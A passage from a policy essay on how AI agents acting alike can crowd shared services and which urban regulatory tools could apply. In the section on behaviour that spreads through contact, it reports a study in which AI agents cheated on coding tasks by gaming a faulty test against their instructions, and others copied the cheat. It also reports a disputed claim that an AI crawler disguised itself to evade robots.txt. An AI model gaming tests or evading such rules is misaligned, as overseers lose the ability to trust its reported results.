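The mixed groups of people and agents are weaker evidence than the all-agent runs because the researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first and completed six of the 24 groups after seeing earlier results. But crowding rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

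### Scarcity and more sophisticated agents

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, March 2026) describes a game in which seven agents compete for a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back, without knowing the capacity. If too many try, the resource overloads.

The agents used very small language models that could run on a device without an internet connection. Each model predicted the next number in a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of trying. Johnson compared five versions of the population. In the simplest, each agent decided by a weighted coin flip. The others added different models, learning from past results, or the ability to form groups with similar agents.

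The added features made overload worse when the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents. When it had room for only one, the most elaborate version overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds. Seven independent agents that each try to use it with a probability of one in seven would overload it in about 26 percent of rounds. When there was room for more than about half the agents, the added features reduced overload, and the most elaborate versions almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents.

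The agents in the most elaborate version tended to form two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for two but fit easily in one with room for four. Grouping still helped when capacity was scarce, because without it even more agents could move together.

I think the paper's title claims too much. The simplest agents performed well under scarcity because Johnson set their probability of attempting to use the resource to match its capacity, which the other agents did not know. The low overload at high capacity may also be partly due to unused capacity, since agents in the grouped version made only three or four attempts per round even when there was room for more. The experiment is better evidence that independent random choices are safe when capacity is scarce than that intelligence is harmful.

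In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial models play a similar game. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the rate would have been 31.25 percent. But the runs differed in other ways besides model size, including the personalities the researchers gave the agents. When the resource had room for one, three agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for three cautious agents.

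These results are a good reason not to assume that more capable agents will share a resource better. They do not show that such agents generally do worse, especially since reasoning reduced crowding for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Behavior that spreads through contact

The agents in the road game acted alike without communicating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents can also become more alike by seeing one another's work. The experiments involved cheating on programming problems rather than sharing a resource. Each problem had a faulty automated test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the test required.

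Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

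Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The tests with the shared record are stronger evidence of contagion, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in those tests.

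An honest agent's warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Afterward, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

If one agent found a way around a booking limit on a shared resource and a shared log recorded the workaround as a success, other agents might copy it even if they would not have tried it on their own.

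### How AI agents compare with drivers and platforms

| | Drivers | Platforms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Choose a route for each trip and change habits slowly | Assign trips continuously | Can make many decisions a minute |
| Number | Limited by people and vehicles | A few large companies in each market | Limited mainly by the cost of computing |
| Similarity | Varied habits, but many use the same app | One system directs many vehicles | Many share a model but have different instructions |
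| Reading a rule | Can read a sign but may ignore it | Need staff or software to apply it | Can read ordinary text but may misapply or ignore it |
| Copying | Each person has to learn separately | Can update a whole fleet at once | An owner can quickly start another copy |

The faster agents make decisions, the less time an authority has to respond. The 60 days in the road game would be 12 weeks of weekday commuting, but agents that made one decision a minute would finish them in an hour. A jam could cause damage before anyone had looked at the data, though a corrected message could also take effect within minutes.

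AI agents also make similar choices in tasks other than picking a route. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, such as naming a city. When the goal was to give a different answer from another player, two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people and 8 percent for two different models. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies then picked the same obscure answer. Matches between copies fell to 12 percent when the models first listed many answers and then chose one at random.

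Agents can read a rule as written, so they should be easier to inform than a scooter company's software, which needs the rule converted into a digital map or data format. But many of Vaid's agents cheated even though their instructions included a rule against it, and in the road game, a reasonable sentence of advice caused the crowding. An authority that writes rules or advice for agents would therefore need to test how groups of them respond.

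Agents are easy to copy, so adding more of them does not necessarily add variety. New drivers each bring their own habits, but a thousand copies of an agent may all make the same mistake. As with drivers who use navigation apps, many separate owners of agents may rely on a few suppliers. Unlike a ride-hailing platform, a model's developer does not usually decide what each agent does.

### What the games leave out

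The road game has two identical roads, and everyone must travel at the same time, whereas a real commuter might leave later, take a train or stay at home. The agents also could not check live traffic before choosing. An agent with live traffic data would have found the empty road, although if many copies had checked at once, they might all have chosen it.

The experiment also leaves out the agents' owners. An owner whose agent spent 95 minutes on the road every day would probably change its instructions or buy a different agent. Such changes could end a jam that lasts for months, but they would do less about one that forms and clears within an hour. Ezaki and colleagues also used the same model for all 50 agents and did not test mixtures, though a real population would probably include several models.

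Simpler software can also make the same choice at the same time. The researchers ran the same game with basic learning programs, which stayed near an even split without any report but swung between the roads when they received travel times. Reporting travel times to GPT-5.4 mini reduced the swings. An authority therefore cannot use the behavior of older software to predict how language models will respond.

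### Crowding outside the laboratory

There is much less field evidence. On August 17, 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft service where programmers store and share code, went down for more than three hours. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, reported that demand from AI coding tools had exceeded the capacity the company had planned for. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported that commits, or saved changes to code, had doubled in four months and that a new peak in traffic caused "capacity failures."

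This is fairly good evidence that AI tools can crowd a shared service through volume alone, but it doesn't show correlated behavior, because traffic can double even if every agent acts independently. To tell whether the agents' behavior was correlated, researchers would need to know which requests came from agents and whether those requests arrived in bursts.

The evidence of correlated behavior is better for people who take advice from AI. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. During the outages, trading by individual investors fell by about 6 percent and stocks moved together less. One common pattern explained 11.4 percent of the variation in short-term price changes across the market, compared with 17 percent at the same times on the preceding days.

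That is a surprisingly large change for a 6 percent fall in individual investors' trading. He could not see what anyone asked ChatGPT or link its use to particular trades, so the result needs confirmation from account records. The result also concerns people who could ignore ChatGPT's advice, as drivers can ignore a navigation app's.

A clearer case of machines crowding a shared resource came during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, when many Waymo cars called on the company's remote staff at once. But those cars belonged to one company, which could suspend the whole service. There is no comparable public record for AI agents that share a model but work for thousands of different owners.

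## Which city instruments could work for AI agents

New York can change what Uber does because it licenses the cars and receives the trip records, but nobody licenses the thousands of people and companies whose AI agents may visit one website in the same minute. Several of the instruments that cities use could still work on AI agents, but often the website's owner would have to apply them.

### What the instruments needed in cities

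Most of the instruments depended on a point of access that the authority controlled. Los Angeles could demand scooter data because it issued the permits, while San Francisco had to ask the state for help with Waymo. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a permit is the login page or programming interface of the service they use. A city controls these only for its own services.

The authority also had to observe what it regulated. New York's toll system records each vehicle that enters the charging zone. A website logs every request too, but its operator often cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent it.

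Street closures, geofences and cordon charges rely on the resource having a location. A booking system's location matters little to its users, but every request has to reach its servers, so they can serve as the boundary. This boundary is more precise than a geofence because a server can tell exactly which requests reach it, while a measured position can be off by 5 meters.

An instrument is more likely to work if the authority can measure the harm. A booking site can measure how long users wait and how many requests fail, but it is much harder to know how much a missed appointment harms someone.

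Finally, cities did best when a few companies were responsible for many vehicles. New York's pay rule reached tens of thousands of drivers through Uber and Lyft. With AI agents, a model's developer could change how every copy behaves, but owners set the agents' tasks, and each owner has little influence on the combined effect.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to behave well to training drivers, and compares systems outside the model, such as identifiers or separate entrances for agents, to traffic lights and speed cameras. It treats the two approaches as complementary. Most city instruments resemble the external systems, so they could work even if an agent's training is imperfect.

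### Identifying agents and recording what they do

A scooter company in Los Angeles reported which scooter made a trip but not who rode it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed something similar for AI, with a separate identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. Two booking agents that use the same model for different people would have different identifiers. According to the paper, identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

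An identifier could also be linked to someone legally responsible for the agent, as a license plate is linked to a car's owner. Chan and colleagues call this *identity binding* in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a legal claim, much as some cities let an independent organization hold raw trip data.

A service can detect correlated behavior and distinguish its likely causes by counting each model's requests per minute, without collecting names. Suppose a booking site receives 600 requests an hour from agents that act independently. About ten arrive each minute, and more than 25 in one minute would be very rare. If 300 arrive at 9:00, something has synchronized them. If 280 of those come from a model that normally accounts for half the traffic, the shared model is a likely cause. If the mix of models is the usual one,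 the cause is more likely a shared message, such as an announcement that new appointments open at 9:00.

However, the service needs a link between 200 agents to find the one operator behind them. A login works only within one service, and several users may share an internet address. An agent can also create sub-agents to divide up a task, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could connect each sub-agent to the agent that created it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that a service could refuse requests from agents that lack certain guarantees, and that governments could receive summary statistics instead of individual records.

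These records would carry some of the same risks as scooter data. A leak could reveal which services a person's agent uses, and criminals could steal an identifier or target agents that handle money. Operators who want to avoid a limit also have a strong incentive to leave the identifier off. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes visibility into agents as still limited, though regulators need it to judge whether their other measures work.

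A seal of approval is not much use unless someone checks the claims behind it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Los Angeles checked scooter companies' reports by taking test rides. A regulator could similarly send out its own AI agents and see whether the operators report them.

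### Rules that agents can read

Websites already publish rules for automated visitors. A file called robots.txt lists the pages that programs should avoid, but the file cannot stop a program that ignores it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that the AI search company Perplexity had retrieved material from test sites whose files barred all such programs. It said Perplexity had disguised its software as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this, and one contested case does not show how common evasion is. But published rules work only if operators cooperate and agents follow the rules, which many of Vaid's agents did not do.

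A service can enforce its rules by refusing requests, much as a geofence can slow a scooter whether or not the rider knows the rule. But it is hard to decide which requests to refuse. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 1,000 are agents, and its test for agents catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the people. The site blocks 900 agents and 450 people, so a third of the visitors it turns away are people.

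Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to a service, which they call an *agent channel*. A service could attract agents to it by allowing more requests there than on the ordinary website. In an emergency, the service could close the agent channel and leave the website open to people, whereas under California's emergency geofences each robotaxi has to move out of the way. This fails if agents keep using the ordinary website, so in early 2025 Chan and colleagues thought services should introduce these channels soon, while agents still had trouble with pages designed for people. Agents have since become much better at using ordinary websites.

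A service could also ask agents to prefer quiet times, as cities use circulation plans to ask apps to prefer main roads. It would be just as unclear how much weight agents must give the request. An agent may read that 9 a.m. is busy and go then anyway because its owner wants the earliest appointment. The wording of the request would also need testing, as Ezaki and colleagues' road game showed.

Giving agents different instructions is safer than giving them all the same one. Suppose a site that can handle 200 requests a minute has to turn away 1,000 agents. If it gives them all a 60-second wait, all 1,000 return a minute later. If it assigns each one a random time in the next ten minutes, about 100 return each minute. The site can enforce these times by rejecting any agent that returns early, without knowing which model the agent uses.

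### Fees that reduce crowding

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish taxes that correct a harm from taxes that redistribute money or pay for oversight. A corrective tax has to apply to something the authority can verify and the payer can reduce, and the thing taxed should be as close as possible to the harm.

A marginal-cost charge for a crowded website would apply to each request. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for the site to respond, and one more request takes a tenth of a second of the server's time, delaying the others by 100 seconds in total. At 30 cents a minute, as in the two-road example, the charge is 50 cents. The charge is zero when nobody is waiting, such as at 3 a.m.

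A flat fee of one cent per request would be simpler. Someone who checks the site five times pays 5 cents, while an agent that checks every second for an hour costs its owner $36. The owner cannot lower the bill by dividing the work among 100 agents. But if the site gives each account 20 free requests so that ordinary users pay nothing, the owner can avoid the whole fee by splitting the requests among 180 accounts.

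The principle behind New York's pay formula could apply to agents that reserve something while their owners decide, although the formula itself has no direct equivalent because software does not earn wages. An agent might hold five appointments and later cancel four, just as a platform keeps drivers waiting in case it needs them. A fee for each hour an appointment stays unconfirmed would make the owner pay for preventing other people from booking it.

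### Taxes that raise money

A *token* is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Developers commonly charge by the token, and several economists and computer scientists have proposed taxing these sales. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support a token tax on consumers to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI reduces demand for human labor. They would exempt sales to businesses, because taxing each stage of production would discourage investment, and they oppose taxing computing hardware for the same reason.

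*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also proposes taxing only final use. Its example is a 10 percent tax on the value of the tokens. The government where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

Such a tax would do little to reduce crowding. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens, at $5 per million, to request an appointment. The request costs one cent, and a 10 percent tax adds a tenth of a cent. The tax is the same at 9 a.m., when the request does 50 cents of harm, as at 3 a.m., when it does none. A business would pay no tax on its agent's requests, although they take up as much server time as a consumer's.

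The tax would also be harder to collect than a website's own fee. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies by language. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check developers' counts, apply an average rate if that fails, and inspect the model's workings as a last resort. They list models that people run on their own hardware as an unsolved problem. Faivre and Cen similarly warn that taxing access to outside models could push companies to develop their own.

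A revenue tax could still help by paying for inspectors, but that funding would be reliable only if the law reserved it for them.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting computation with tradable allowances, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. According to the paper, some existing emissions schemes give each company allowances for a fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 0.9, a company that used 1,000 units receives 900 and has to become more efficient or buy allowances from others. More often, the allowance depends on how much a company produces and on a standard for how efficiently it should produce.

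Either method could reward efficient computing, but neither would prevent agents from crowding one service. A company could stay well within its yearly allowance while all its agents request appointments at 9:00. The limit has to apply to the service itself to relieve the crowding.

### Limits on requests and bookings

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests a service accepts from one user in a given time, and a *quota* caps how much of a resource one user can take. A service can introduce both without anyone else's cooperation. They suit a server with a fixed capacity, because the harm from extra requests rises sharply once the server is full. In Weitzman's analysis, a cap works better than a fee in that situation.

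But a limit works only if the service can tell users apart. If each account can make 60 requests an hour, someone with 60 accounts can make 3,600. New York's license freeze had a milder version of this problem, since drivers could share a car to get more hours out of each license. A car costs thousands of dollars, though, while an extra account may cost nothing.

A *Sybil attack* uses many false identities to defeat a system. Chan and colleagues cite a person who used software to generate music, created fake accounts to stream it on Spotify, and collected millions of dollars. Verifying accounts makes this harder, but people can still lend or sell their identities. Verification can also shut out people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

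Limiting the number of agents per person would do little, because one fast agent can do the work of 100 slow ones. A better rule counts all the requests made on a person's behalf, including those from sub-agents. Operators will still adapt to whatever the service measures, as ride-hailing companies did when they locked drivers out of their apps to raise the companies' utilization rates. For example, if a site limits how many sessions a user can have open at once, an agent can log out and back in between requests.

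Per-person limits also do nothing about correlated behavior. If 1,000 people's agents each send one request at exactly 9:00, nobody has exceeded a limit, but the server may still fail. The server also needs a limit on total requests and a way to spread out those above it, such as the random return times described above.

### Bans on shared rent-setting software

When many agents crowd a resource because they share a model, their owners may not have done anything unusual, so an authority could regulate the shared software instead. Several cities have done this with rent-setting software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants sued, arguing that it let landlords collude to raise rents. Shelterforce's *Legislators push back against rent setting software* (2025) cites a White House estimate that such software cost renters almost $4 billion in 2023.

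In September 2024, San Francisco became the first US jurisdiction to ban such software. By February 2026 there were 13 local bans, according to *A Year of Local Action for Renters* (2026) by Local Progress, a network of local officials that campaigned for them. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) says that tenants can claim three times their losses or $2,000 per violation under Philadelphia's ban. A lawsuit there already relies on the ban.

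The software has been hard to define. Berkeley, California, passed its ban in March 2025, and RealPage sued. That November, while the case was pending, the City of Berkeley (2025) replaced the term "algorithmic devices" with "coordinated pricing algorithms." The new term is narrower, since a landlord's own spreadsheet might count as an algorithmic device but does not coordinate prices. RealPage dropped its case in January 2026, so no court ruled on the ordinance. The company cannot bring the same claims again.

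New York State's ban, the first by a state, took effect in December 2025, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of it. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects to some extent. A law restricting such speech must fit its purpose reasonably well, and Caproni thought this one would probably fail that test, though she called it a "close call." The state asked her to reconsider, and RealPage urged her to stand by the ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

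The ruling is preliminary and does not bind courts in California or Pennsylvania, so the city bans there remain in force. But the ruling gives software companies a serious argument against those bans.

A ban would rarely make sense for a booking agent, which is useful as long as its copies do not all choose the same thing. A rule could instead require developers to spread users across options that are equally good for them. Suppose ten offices each have 100 appointments, and 1,000 people have no preference among them. If all the agents choose the same office, 900 people get no appointment, compared with about 38 if each agent chooses at random. Such a rule is harder to justify when one office is farther away, because the developer would then be sending some users there for other people's benefit, as Google did with its altered routes.

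Under the reasoning in the RealPage case, a rule about the bookings an agent makes might be easier to defend than one about the advice it gives, though the distinction is less clear if the user approves each booking. Cities also had an advantage in regulating rent-setting software, because the landlords own buildings within city limits. A city could probably regulate how local hotels or parking garages use shared software, but it has much less power over a model developer in another state.

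### An office with 100 appointments a day

Public bodies were dealing with mass automated comments and bookings before AI agents were common. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to change internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. In Britain, resellers used bots to book driving tests and sold them to learners for several times the official fee. In November 2025, the government announced that only learners would be able to book tests. These cases are good evidence of impersonation and hoarding by a few operators, but they do not show what happens when thousands of independent agents make the same choice.

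Suppose a public office offers 100 appointments a day and 400 people want one. Eighty of them have urgent needs and would each lose $100 without an appointment, perhaps in missed work. The other 320 would each lose $20. Half of each group use AI agents, which book much faster than people. At best, the office could serve all 80 urgent applicants and 20 others, which would prevent $8,400 in losses.

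| Method | Urgent applicants served | Losses prevented | Who is at a disadvantage | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 | $3,600 | People without agents | Book many and resell them |
| The same, with one booking per verified person | 20 | $3,600 | People without agents | Borrow identities |
| $20 fee | 60 | $6,800 | People who cannot afford it | Buy several and resell them |
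| Lottery among verified people | 20 | $3,600 | Nobody in particular | Borrow identities |
| 60 places for urgent cases, lottery for the rest | 62 | About $7,000 | People who cannot prove urgency | Claim false urgency |

If the office serves people in order of arrival, agents take every appointment within seconds, and on average a fifth of the appointments go to urgent applicants. A quota of one booking per person doesn't change this, because each agent already acts for one person. The quota does matter when a reseller tries to book 50 appointments. A reseller might allocate appointments efficiently by finding buyers with urgent needs, but would keep most of the benefit, like the owner of a scarce ride-hailing license.

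The fee row assumes that a $20 fee deters everyone except 60 urgent applicants and 40 others. There are then 100 applicants for 100 appointments, so speed no longer matters, and the office collects $2,000. But the other 20 urgent applicants cannot afford the fee, and they may be the people who need a public office most. Many offices also have no legal power to charge such a fee. Because appointments are worth up to $100 to some people, the office would also have to tie each booking to a name to prevent resale.

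If 400 people enter a lottery for 100 appointments, each has a one-in-four chance, with or without an agent. A lottery helps urgent applicants no more than first come, first served does, but it removes the incentive to apply first. If 200 agents checked the site every second for an hour, they would send 720,000 requests, while the lottery needs only 400 entries. The office has to verify identities, because someone who added 1,000 false entries to the 400 real ones could expect to win about 71 of the 100 appointments.

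Reserving 60 places for people who can prove urgency gives slightly better results than the fee and does not depend on income. The other 20 urgent applicants enter the lottery for the remaining 40 places, and about two of them win. For this method to work, staff must be able to check claims quickly, because AI can also write a convincing false letter. An office without enough staff for this might do better with a plain lottery.

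A refundable deposit could discourage people from booking appointments they will not use. Bornstein and Bedi point to Michigan's bottle deposit, which led people to return 95 percent of bottles after a year. With a $20 deposit, someone who attends gets the money back, while a reseller with 50 unsold appointments loses $1,000. The office would need to waive the deposit for people who cannot afford it, and keep a telephone line or counter open for those who do not use AI.

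Public comments need a different approach because they do not compete for a fixed number of places. An agency can group similar comments and answer each argument once, however many people or agents made it. This saves staff time but does not show how many people hold each view. The agency could learn that better from a survey.

### Who could use each instrument

| Instrument | What favors it for AI agents | What works against it | Who is best placed to use it |
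|---|---|---|---|
| Data mandate | The service can log every request | Agents can hide, and their owners are numerous | Service owner for logs, national regulator for identifiers |
| Closure or geofence | All requests pass through the server | The service may mistake people for agents | Service owner |
| Circulation plan | Agents can read ordinary text | The service cannot control how they weigh it | Service owner |
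| Charge per request | The service can measure delay and collect the fee | Some people cannot pay | Service owner |
| Token tax | Developers already bill by the token | It ignores when and where agents cause crowding | National government, for revenue |
| Cap or quota | The service knows its own capacity | One user can pose as many | Service owner, with verified identities |
| Charge for waiting time | The service can time each unconfirmed booking | Users may need time to decide | Service owner |
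| Rule for shared software | A few developers supply many agents | Harm is hard to trace to a model, and speech law may protect advice | National regulator, or a city for local businesses |

The service owner appears so often because the server meets most of the conditions that made instruments work in cities. But a private owner's aims may differ from the public's. A ticket seller earns the same from a reseller as from a fan, and a shop might limit agents to stop customers from comparing prices. Competition and consumer law would have to deal with that.

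A city is also a service owner, so it can set limits and hold lotteries for its own permits, courts and clinics. When it buys an AI agent, it can use the contract to require activity records. It can also regulate agents that act through vehicles on its streets, as far as state law allows. A small town may have to rely on its booking software supplier, so several towns could agree on the same requirements.

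National regulators are better placed to handle anything that has to work across services. Chan and colleagues note that an identifier is useful only if other parties recognize it, so 50 local formats would achieve little. A national regulator could also require developers to test how groups of copies of an agent share a limited resource, since no single website's operator can see enough of their behavior. National rules should not preempt the limits that cities and other owners set on their own services, because the owners may need to change those limits within minutes.

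### The case for relying on existing law

Contract and liability law may already cover many of these problems. A website can ban resale in its terms, then cancel the bookings of an operator who breaks those terms and sue the operator. An owner who tells an agent to use false names is as responsible as one who types them in. Relying on existing law also avoids having to define an AI agent, which could be as difficult as defining rent software was for Berkeley.

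The RealPage litigation supports this view. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators under ordinary antitrust law, without relying on the city bans. On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

But the first of those lawsuits dates from late 2022, so compensation took almost four years, and it totals less than a tenth of the White House estimate of renters' losses for 2023 alone. In July 2026, the Tennessee court ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions but not recover their residents' losses, because the private settlements had already resolved those claims (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

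The renters also had identifiable companies to sue and an alleged agreement to challenge. A reseller who hoards appointments under false names is a similar target, and existing law could work fairly well if the office can identify the reseller. It would help much less when 1,000 people's agents each make one lawful request at 9:00. Each request may cause 50 cents' worth of delay, which is too little to sue over, and none of the owners has broken a contract or agreed to anything with the others.
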